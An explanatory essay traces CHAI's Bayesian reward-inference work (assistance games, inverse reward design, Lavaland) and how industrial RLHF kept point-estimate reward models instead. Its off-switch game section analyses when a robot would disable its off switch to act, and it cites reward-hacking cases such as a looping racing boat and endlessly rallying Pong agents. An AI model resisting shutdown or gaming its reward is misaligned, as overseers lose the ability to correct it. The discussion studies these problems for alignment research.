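# Why Bayesian reward inference was only partly taken up in industrial RLHF

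## Learning a goal from human feedback, with and without uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, receives a number as its reward, and changes its behavior to earn more. The rule that assigns these numbers is called a reward function. Chess has a natural one based on who wins, but helpful conversation doesn't, so a designer must either write a reward function by hand or have a model learn one from people's judgments. The best-known way of learning one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model of human judgments, then train the AI system to produce outputs that this model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it for Claude.

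However it is produced, the reward function a system trains on is a proxy reward, which can differ from what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust so that it can collect more, and a boat in a racing game that loops in place for points instead of winning the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. Learning the reward from people does not remove the problem, because many reward functions fit any finite set of human judgments. A developer can train on the function that fits best, or keep all the plausible functions and assign a probability to each. Companies that train language models have mostly picked one function, although a research group at Berkeley had argued for keeping the probabilities.

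That group is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, launched it at the University of California, Berkeley in August 2016, mostly with a grant of about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described the plan as training systems to "understand what a human really wants, rather than just relying on initial programming". CHAI's researchers asked how a machine should behave if its programmed goal may not be the goal people have. Between 2016 and 2018 they worked out two formal answers, the assistance game and inverse reward design. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one reward function, which the machine does not know at the start. Inverse reward design infers the true reward from a proxy reward and the setting its designer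 had in mind.

### Two candidate rewards and one observation

Both answers use Bayes' rule, which a small example can show. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. Her reward function gives points for arriving quickly and deducts some for driving on grass, but has no term for lava. Suppose Alice is either indifferent to lava or averse to it, and if averse would deduct 50 points for touching it. The prior, or the probability before seeing any evidence, is 0.5 for each possibility.

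The one observation is the reward function that Alice wrote. To learn from it, the robot needs a likelihood, meaning the chance that Alice would have written this function under each possibility. Say that she tested the robot on ground with a little lava. If she were indifferent, she would very probably leave lava out, with a chance of 0.9. If she were averse, she would probably have noticed the lava and added a penalty, so the chance of her leaving it out is only 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

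P(indifferent | no lava term) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The remaining 0.1 goes to "averse". Together, these two probabilities form a reward posterior, a probability distribution over possible reward functions given the evidence so far. A point estimate is a single best-fitting reward function, here "indifferent", with no record of how uncertain it is.

Now the robot comes to a lava field, and a shortcut across it would save time worth 1 point. With the point estimate, the robot crosses. With the posterior, the expected value of crossing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 50) = −4, while going round is worth 0, so the robot goes round.

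*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), another Berkeley paper, points out that maximizing expected reward over a posterior is equivalent to planning with the posterior's mean. In the example, the mean reward function subtracts 5 points for lava, so a robot using only that function would also take the detour. But suppose the robot can ask Alice first. There is a 0.9 chance that she allows the shortcut, worth 1 point, and a 0.1 chance that she forbids it and the robot takes the detour, worth 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.9 points, and is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is smaller than that. The robot cannot work this out from the mean function, which is the same whether lava certainly subtracts 5 points or probably subtracts nothing but may subtract 50. So a system can replace its posterior with the mean and lose nothing if it never asks a question,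 never gets new evidence and has no special aversion to risk.

The likelihoods matter as much as the prior. If Alice's test ground had no lava, her function would be equally probable whether she minded lava or not, and the posterior would stay at 0.5 for each. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the set of possible true rewards has a prior and that computing an approximate posterior over it is feasible. The computation takes one line with two candidates, but it is much harder for a reward function with billions of parameters.

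### The RLHF recipe

Researchers first applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games, and later to summarizing text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard for language models, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3. This version has three steps.

1. Demonstrations. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves.
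2. Comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and gives back one number.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels, and OpenAI trained it to raise its score from the reward model. A KL penalty, which is a charge for moving the trained model's output distribution away from that of the model it started from, limited how far the training could go.

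Other companies copied the recipe because of its results. Labelers preferred outputs from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 about 85% of the time. OpenAI used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout, partly to save computing power and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

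### From comparisons to a score

People cannot easily say that a response deserves 3.7 points, but they can say which of two responses is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts such choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the chance that a labeler prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. These chances depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. OpenAI therefore shifted the scores to make the contractors' demonstrations average zero.

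Training the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. If every setting of the parameters is equally probable beforehand, the setting that makes those choices most probable is also the peak of the Bayesian posterior. Under that assumption, the reward model in RLHF is roughly the peak of a posterior over rewards, without the information about how wide the posterior is.

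The missing uncertainty is easy to overlook because the formula itself outputs probabilities. Suppose a reward model scores response A one point above response B. It may have trained on thousands of similar pairs in which about 73% of labelers chose the response like A. The remaining doubt then comes from noise in human judgments, and more labels would confirm the 73% without raising it. Or the model may have trained on nothing that resembles A or B, in which case the one-point gap is a guess and the true gap could as well be 3 or −2. This uncertainty from lack of data is called epistemic, and more data would reduce it, but the score gap is the same in both cases and so doesn't show whether it is present.

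InstructGPT's comparison data were noisy, with labelers agreeing with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally contentious, each labeler would side with the majority about 84% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would miss about 16% of individual choices. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their labelers at a time. These models predicted those labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining labelers' choices with 69.6%. By this rough estimate, more than half of the models' errors would come from disagreement that more data could not remove. However, these figures describe ordinary test prompts. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward outputs that nobody has compared, and average test accuracy is a poor guide to how well the reward model judges those outputs.

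Some disagreement between labelers reflects real differences in taste rather than noise. Seven labelers in ten might like a long answer and the other three dislike it, with all ten sure of their preference. A single Bradley-Terry score treats that split the same way as ten labelers who are all unsure. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists whether developers treat disagreement as noise or as signal among the questions that companies leave unanswered.

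### Training after pretraining in 2026

Leading companies no longer use the three-step recipe in its 2022 form. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the changes. In 2024 open recipes added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, between training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning. In January 2025 DeepSeek centered the training of its R1 model on large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a unit test or a known answer rather than from a model of human judgment. In 2026 several developers began to train separate specialist models, for example for mathematics or coding, and then to train one final model to match the specialists' outputs. DeepSeek V4 has more than ten such specialists and Kimi K3 has nine, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement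 Learning from Human Feedback*.

For open-ended tasks, which have no unit tests, developers have also turned to rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a method in which a language model judges a response on each of several written criteria, and the trainer combines the judgments into one scalar reward. Human comparisons also remain in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that paid crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", though it does not explain how their choices enter the training. The published recipes in Lambert and Timbers's survey vary considerably, but none lists a step that keeps a probability distribution over reward functions.

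### Four parts of the Bayesian proposal

It would be too simple to say that industry rejected the Berkeley proposal, because the proposal has several parts and a developer can adopt some without the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out all four in the introduction to their paper:

- (a) A stated goal is evidence about what people want. It does not define what they want.
- (b) The system keeps a distribution over possible goals.
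- (c) Where that distribution is wide, the system acts cautiously or asks for help.
- (d) The system reads human feedback through a model of how people produce it.

The need for a feedback model (d) is perhaps the least obvious. Stanford's *Inversion*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, gives the example of two academic reviewers. One is a professor with a light teaching load who writes 800 words per review, and the other is a postdoc who writes 400, working at midnight after a 60-hour week. A system that treats length as a sign of care will conclude that the professor is more thorough. Behavior depends on people's circumstances as well as on what they think, and the inference goes wrong if the model leaves the circumstances out.

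RLHF kept a simple model of how people give feedback, the Bradley-Terry model, which allows for mistakes. The model depends only on the scores of the two responses, so it leaves out fatigue, the order of the responses and the identity of the labeler. RLHF also partly kept the idea that goals are evidence. Developers treat each comparison as evidence when they fit the reward model, but the reinforcement learning step then maximizes the fitted score, minus the KL penalty, as if it were the goal.

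Industrial RLHF mostly omitted the distribution over goals (b) and the caution or questions that depend on it (c). OpenAI still did not trust its reward model completely. Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model, and they noted that developers can keep collecting comparisons on the newest model and retrain. These precautions guard against a wrong reward without requiring an estimate of where it is likely to be wrong.

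Lambert and colleagues noted in 2023 that RLHF papers also seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, the older field CHAI drew on, which studies how to infer rewards from behavior. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable form of RLHF. That is plausible for the early years, when the main difficulty was getting the method to work at all. It does not explain why the distribution stayed out of the standard recipe after 2022, when the method was stable and companies had far more money and computing power to spend on it.

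## Inverse reward design and assistance games, 2016 to 2018

CHAI's first formal proposal grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function by assuming that the person does the task well. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two flaws in using this method to give machines human goals. The first is that a robot that sees someone head for the coffee machine every morning could learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to bring the person coffee. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

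The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is only trying to get the task done, so it doesn't allow for deliberate teaching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because a good lesson would include where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate.

### Two players with one reward function

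The assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, begins with a random draw of the person's reward parameters, θ. The person sees θ, but the robot knows only the prior over its possible values. At every step, both players observe the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other chose. They share a single reward, which depends on θ, so teaching and asking questions benefit both players whenever they help the robot increase that reward. Neither behavior has to be programmed separately.

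In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this behavior infers from the two staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's choice of one of each therefore loses 0.02 points at first but gains 4.1 later. By the same arithmetic, one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

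Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 reward functions. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning estimated the reward more accurately from instructive demonstrations than from merely expert ones. It learned most when it assumed that the person was fairly good at the task but not perfect.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a study in which people chose ingredients for a recipe that a robot had to work out. Participants did better with a robot that expected them to teach than with one that used inverse reinforcement learning, although many described behaving the same way with both. One participant said she always picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. It seems that people teach whether or not the robot expects it, and that a robot learns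 faster if its model of them accounts for this.

However, the robot also has to interpret the lesson correctly. In the doctoral thesis *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyzed a game in which the person's actions serve only as a code for the robot. Such codes can achieve optimal learning, but they can also perform arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes them differently from how the person meant them.

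Finding the best strategies for two players with private information can, in general, require computation that grows doubly exponentially. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. The 2016 paper proves that any assistance game can be rewritten as a planning problem for a single agent, and that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ, so a reward posterior can replace the whole history of the game. The rewritten problem is still difficult to solve. It also assumes that both players follow a plan they agreed on in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

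### The off-switch game

A robot that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to protect itself, because it cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. Their game is a small assistance game in which the robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling the switch.
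- It can announce the action and wait, and the person then either allows the action or presses the switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The person knows what the action is worth to them, but the robot has only a probability distribution over that value.

Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good. With U for the value of the action, the general formula for the advantage of waiting over the next best option is:

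Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

In the example this is 4, the smaller of 8 and 4. The advantage is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning shows that free information can never make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

A robot that replaces the distribution with a point estimate of 4 points, and treats that estimate as certain, expects a rational person to allow the action every time, so it gains nothing by waiting. If there is any chance that the person will press the switch by mistake, it does better to act at once. For the uncertain robot, if the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e. This is more than the 4 points it expects from acting at once as long as e is below one third.

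The result also depends on the robot treating a press of the switch as evidence about the goal. If the robot instead models the switch as a random event with a 20% chance of turning it off, whatever the action is worth, then waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points. Disabling the switch and acting is worth the full 4 points, so the robot should disable it.

For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, the advantage of waiting becomes:

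Δ = σ² × (sensitivity) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled)

Sensitivity is how much the person's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, when the action gets slightly better. More uncertainty and a more discerning person both favor waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would be almost no evidence of whether the car was driving badly, so the car should not offer one.

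A robot that has no idea what people want is useless, so designers cannot just make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. The off-switch result is therefore an argument for accurate uncertainty. This is a demanding requirement, since an overconfident posterior leads to the same problem as a point estimate.

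The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal, which matters in practice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide whether to act.

Later work has kept the main result but narrowed it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that this choice depends on five statistics. It calls the original assumptions about the shape of the belief and of the errors typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a stage in which the robot estimates the person's preferences with a machine-learning model. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper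 concludes that developers should not build AI systems on models that do not account for uncertainty, which would include reward models that output a single score. But uncertainty may not be sufficient, and the proof assumes that both sides know the same prior.

There may also be other ways to make a machine accept being switched off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for agents whose preferences are neutral between running for a longer or shorter time, which would not require uncertainty about the goal. It also describes an argument by Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, that rewarding deference in training could make it stable. A company convinced by either has less reason to compute a reward posterior.

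### A written reward function as evidence

The off-switch game starts with the robot's belief about the goal. Inverse reward design (IRD) forms that belief from the proxy reward a designer writes. IRD can be seen as an assistance game in which the person's only move is to write the proxy reward.

Hadfield-Menell defends asking people for a reward function even if the robot won't take it literally, using the example of a robot arm with seven joints. Nobody can steer such an arm by controlling each motor, but people can say where it should go and what it should avoid, and let an optimizer work out the movements.

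An IRD problem has five ingredients:

1. A set of possible true reward functions. The Bayesian version adds a prior over them.
2. The training environment that the designer had in mind, without any rewards attached.
3. The set of proxy rewards that the designer could have written.
4. A model of how the robot would behave in the training environment under each proxy reward.
5. The proxy reward that the designer did write.

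The central assumption is that a designer is likely to choose a proxy reward to the extent that it produces truly good behavior in the training environment. The assumption doesn't cover behavior elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret ordinary speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. IRD likewise interprets a reward function in light of the alternatives the designer could have written and the environment the designer was looking at.

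The method uses reward functions that are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass squares on a route. Let w be the true weights and p the proxy weights. Let f(p) be the average features that the robot collects in the training environment when it optimizes p. The true value of that behavior is w·f(p), meaning each feature multiplied by its true weight and added up. The likelihood is:

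P(p | w) = exp(β w·f(p)) / Z(w)

The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0 the designer picks at random, and the proxy carries no information. As β grows, the designer becomes more and more likely to pick the best available proxy. Bayes' rule then gives the reward posterior:

P(w | p) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·f(p)) / Z(w)

### The normalizing constant

Z(w) makes the probabilities of all the proxies that the designer could have written add up to 1:

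Z(w) = sum over every possible proxy q of exp(β w·f(q))

The normalizing term in inverse reward design depends on w, the unknown true reward, so the calculation must include it. Bayesian calculations can often ignore such a term because it is the same for every hypothesis.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two possible proxies, one leading to behavior X and the other to behavior Y, and the designer chose the one for X. Candidate A for the true reward gives X 1 point and Y 0 points. Candidate B gives X 11 points and Y 10. Both candidates score X one point higher than Y, so they should explain the choice equally well. Without Z, and with β = 1, candidate B would look e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as A, only because it gives both behaviors 10 more points. With Z, both candidates give the observed choice a probability of 73%.

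This is the same figure that the Bradley-Terry model gives for a difference of 1, because the IRD likelihood reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula when there are only two options. Inference from a designed reward function takes much more work, however. A labeler compares two responses that already exist, while a designer chooses a reward function from an enormous set, and someone has to work out the behavior that each alternative would have produced. With ten features and ten possible weights for each, there are ten billion possible proxy reward functions.

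The sum is therefore too long to compute, and each term requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the likelihood "doubly intractable" and offer two approximations.

The first, called Sample-Z, replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The robot solves the planning problem for each sampled proxy once and reuses the results for every candidate w. The researchers found that adding w itself to the sample helped. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell suggests that this is because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and the behavior that is best for w produces the largest term. Adding w means solving one more planning problem per candidate, which is feasible only where planning takes fairly little compute.

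The second approximation, called MaxEnt-Z, replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the routes the robot could take:

Z(w) ≈ ( sum over every route of exp(w·features of the route) )^β

This turns IRD into a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the designer's proxy reward, treats that behavior as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from those demonstrations. The more reliable the designer is assumed to be, the larger β is.

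### An example with unfamiliar lava

Suppose the training environment contains no lava and the proxy reward gives lava a weight of 0. The robot considers three possible true weights for a lava crossing, −10, 0 and +10, with equal prior probability. The proxy provides no evidence about which is correct, because the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the likelihood and in every term of Z. Each candidate therefore keeps its probability of one third.

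In the test environment, the robot can cross lava for 5 points plus the true lava weight, or take a detour for 3 points.

| True lava weight | Lava route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| +10 | 15 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |
| Worst case | −5 | 3 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally crosses the lava, because 5 is more than 3. A robot that maximizes its average reward over the posterior also crosses, since the posterior's mean weight for lava is also 0. Only a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined IRD with risk-averse planning.

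The detour is not obviously the right choice, though. It scores 2 points less than the lava route on average, and 12 points less if lava is good. The worst-case rule makes sense if a loss is much worse than a missed gain, or if the prior is wrong that unfamiliar terrain is equally likely to be good or bad. If the prior is wrong, a better one would also solve the problem. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three weights, the lava route is worth only 2 points on average, so even a robot that plans with the mean takes the detour.

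As with Alice's shortcut, asking first would be better than following either rule if the penalty for asking is small. Here it would raise the average reward from 5 points to about 7.7, minus that penalty.

### Worst-case planning in practice

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot draw several sets of reward weights from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst-case reward across them. They also had to choose whether to take the worst case over the whole route or separately at each step, and which baseline to measure rewards against, because adding a constant to a reward function changes the worst-case comparison but not the behavior used to infer the weights.

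A robot that plans for the worst case among sampled reward functions can pick one worst case for the whole route or a new one at each step. A single worst case works only if one of the samples gives low reward to every dangerous kind of terrain. If the robot picks a new one at each step, it is enough for one sample to give low reward to lava and another to give low reward to some other danger. "Inverse Reward Design" found the step-by-step version much more robust in its tests.

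The other choice is the zero point. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which behavior is best, but it can change which function looks like the worst case, so the robot must measure every reward function against a common baseline. The researchers tried the robot's starting position, its typical behavior in training, and an average over all possible routes. Typical training behavior worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route like the ones it knew. The researchers expected the best baseline to vary with the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, still lists several ways to plan cautiously with an IRD posterior, including taking the worst case over steps or routes and comparing with a baseline.

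### The Lavaland experiments

The main test of IRD used a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions across dirt, grass and lava to reach a target. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared how often the robot's route touched lava when it used IRD, under each of the two approximations, and when it optimized the proxy reward literally.

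The test had four versions. In the side-effects version, the robot had a sensor reading for each type of terrain, including lava, but the designer had never had to account for lava in the reward function. In the reward-hacking version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. At test, lava produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other, so a robot that relied on the first would head for the lava.

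The two harder versions had no lava reading. Each terrain type produced a noisy pattern of 50 numbers, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass with rewards of +1, +0.1 and −0.2. In the other, the designer first trained a classifier to recognize the three familiar terrains and then assigned a reward to each.

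IRD reliably avoided lava in the first two versions, and did about as well when the designer fitted the reward to the raw numbers. The version with a classifier was much harder for every method. The classifier had to label each lava square as something familiar, and there was a good chance that it would label at least one as the target. This discarded most of the evidence that something was unfamiliar before IRD was applied to the reward function. This result is probably the most relevant to modern systems, in which a neural network usually processes the input before the system assigns it a reward.

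The experiments have some weaknesses as a test of the method. The measure counts only contact with lava, so a robot that refused to enter any unfamiliar square, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score. The researchers also chose the planning method by comparing options on the side-effects and reward-hacking versions, which then formed half of the main experiment. No human designers took part. The proxy rewards were random in the first two versions, and the researchers set them in the other two.

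Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged three limits of IRD. Their inference method requires solving planning problems explicitly, which is a bottleneck in complex environments. Risk-averse planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so their robot would stay away from "a giant pot of gold". Their model of designers allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones.

The IRD experiments also used only linear reward functions, and the posterior can be accurate only if the prior includes something close to the true reward. If the terrain features in Lavaland had been color values, for example, no weighted sum of red, green and blue would have captured what Alice wanted. The researchers hoped to scale IRD up with faster, learned planners, and expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the most important use of the posterior.

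### Asking the designer

In 2018, *Active Inverse Reward Design* took up the suggestion about questions. Ordinary IRD learns only which behavior is best in the training environment, which can leave much of the reward function undetermined. Suppose Alice is designing a flight-booking assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her reward function penalizes price and layovers, and in training it correctly picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight. She doesn't notice that she forgot about overnight flights, and IRD doesn't reveal the omission, because the $7 flight would have been the best choice with or without a penalty for flying overnight.

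In the active method, Alice picks the best of a small set of reward functions. She might choose between two that both ignore layovers, where one leads to an overnight flight for $6 and the other to a daytime flight for $8. Neither is the flight she wants most, but her choice shows how much she minds flying overnight. The method selects questions by expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain even if her true reward function were known. Without the subtraction, the method could favor questions whose answers are hard to predict only because the questions are confusing.

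Small questions also make the computation much easier, because the normalizing constant has one term for each option in the question instead of one for every reward function Alice could have written. The researchers solved the planning problems in advance for a pool of 100 proxies, so choosing between a few fixed options required no planning while Alice was answering.

"Active Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects. Each experiment had 20 questions and used 100 new test environments. In a version with 10,000 possible reward functions, small enough to run inverse reward design (IRD) exactly, small random questions led to better test performance than IRD after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did better still. A quick method of building questions one option at a time did as well as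 a search over 10,000 random questions.

A posterior can be narrow and still wrong if the candidates exclude the true reward function. When the true reward function was quadratic but the method assumed it was linear, the posterior narrowed around a wrong answer and the robot performed badly. When the candidates included quadratic functions, the method recovered quadratic rewards even though all its questions were about linear ones.

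The simulated "designer" in these tests chose answers using the same formula and error rate that the inference assumed. Real people would fit the formula less well. Like IRD, the method also cannot learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training, so the robot would learn nothing about lava from the questions unless the training environment contained lava.

### One reward function per environment

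Designers usually test a reward function in several environments, and a change that fixes one often breaks another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* lets them write a separate proxy reward for each environment. IRD treats each proxy as evidence about one true reward function and multiplies the likelihoods. Unlike the other two IRD papers, this one had human participants. Thirty people designed rewards for a grid world with five environments, and 60 designed them for a seven-joint robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase.

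Across the two studies, people took 51.4% less time on average when they wrote a separate reward for each environment than when they wrote one reward for all of them, and they rated the process 84.6% higher for ease of use. Regret, the true reward a robot loses by planning with the wrong reward function, was 69.8% lower in environments the designers had not seen.

Part of this improvement might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task. To check, the researchers also applied IRD to the single joint reward. This reduced its regret in the grid world, so the inference helped by itself, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

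Three follow-up studies, with 80 participants each, found smaller gains, averaging 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. Separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the whole task. The saving in time was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. In all these studies the researchers showed participants the route the robot should take, so the results measure how well people can translate a known goal into numbers, but not how well the method works for someone still deciding what they want.

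In both the divide-and-conquer studies and the tests of active IRD, the robot planned with the mean of the posterior. The researchers acknowledged that this ignores uncertainty, and in the divide-and-conquer studies they chose it for simplicity. By 2018, Berkeley's follow-ups were using the posterior to combine evidence and choose questions, but the robot acted on a single reward function.

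## Whether RLHF had a designer's reward to invert, from 2017

While Berkeley's researchers studied how a robot should interpret a written reward function, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind found a practical way to train systems without writing one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they asked people to compare short video clips of an agent's behavior and learned a reward function from their choices. RLHF for language models later used the same idea, with pairs of responses in place of clips.

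This suggests why IRD never became part of RLHF. IRD infers the true reward from a proxy reward that a designer wrote, and in RLHF no designer writes one.

### Learning from short clips

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks that people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate or put into a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watches two one- to two-second clips and picks the better one, calls a tie or says they can't tell. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs the person can't judge.

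Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning changes its behavior to raise its predicted reward. The system picks pairs of clips from that behavior and sends them to a person to compare. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two clips' scores into the chance that a person prefers one to the other. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This keeps the predicted chance between 5% and 95%, which limits the effect of any single wrong answer.

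The first tests used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent. They covered the on-screen score in the Atari games with a black rectangle. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level.

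The researchers then trained behaviors that had no existing reward function. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

Human feedback was cheap to collect. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari experiment cost about $25. Human feedback sometimes worked better than the real reward. In the original version of Enduro, where the aim is to pass other cars, people favored clips in which the car was catching up, which gave the agent something to learn from before it had passed any cars.

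### Matching the five ingredients of IRD

An IRD problem has five ingredients, and the 2017 method supplies some of them.

| Ingredient of IRD | Nearest counterpart in the 2017 method |
|---|---|
| Possible true rewards, with a prior | All functions that the reward network can represent, with a mild preference for small parameters |
| Training environment | The simulated robots and Atari games |
| Proxy rewards the designer could have written | None |
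| Model of the agent's behavior under each proxy | The reinforcement learning algorithm, though fitting the reward model doesn't require it |
| The proxy reward the designer wrote | None, unless the learned reward model or the instructions to labelers count |

The learned reward model is a proxy reward because the agent trains on it, but it doesn't fit IRD's central assumption that a designer tends to choose a proxy that leads to good behavior in the training environment. The reward model gets its parameters by fitting comparisons, and a good fit doesn't guarantee good behavior. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent in the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. IRD would treat that reward model as evidence that its designer wanted long rallies.

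Inverting the reward model would also gain nothing. Training computes it from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's goals than they do. The exception is when a developer trains several reward models, looks at the behavior each one produces, and keeps the best. IRD assumes this kind of choice, but the choice provides little evidence. Choosing among eight reward models gives at most three bits of information, the same maximum as three either-or comparisons.

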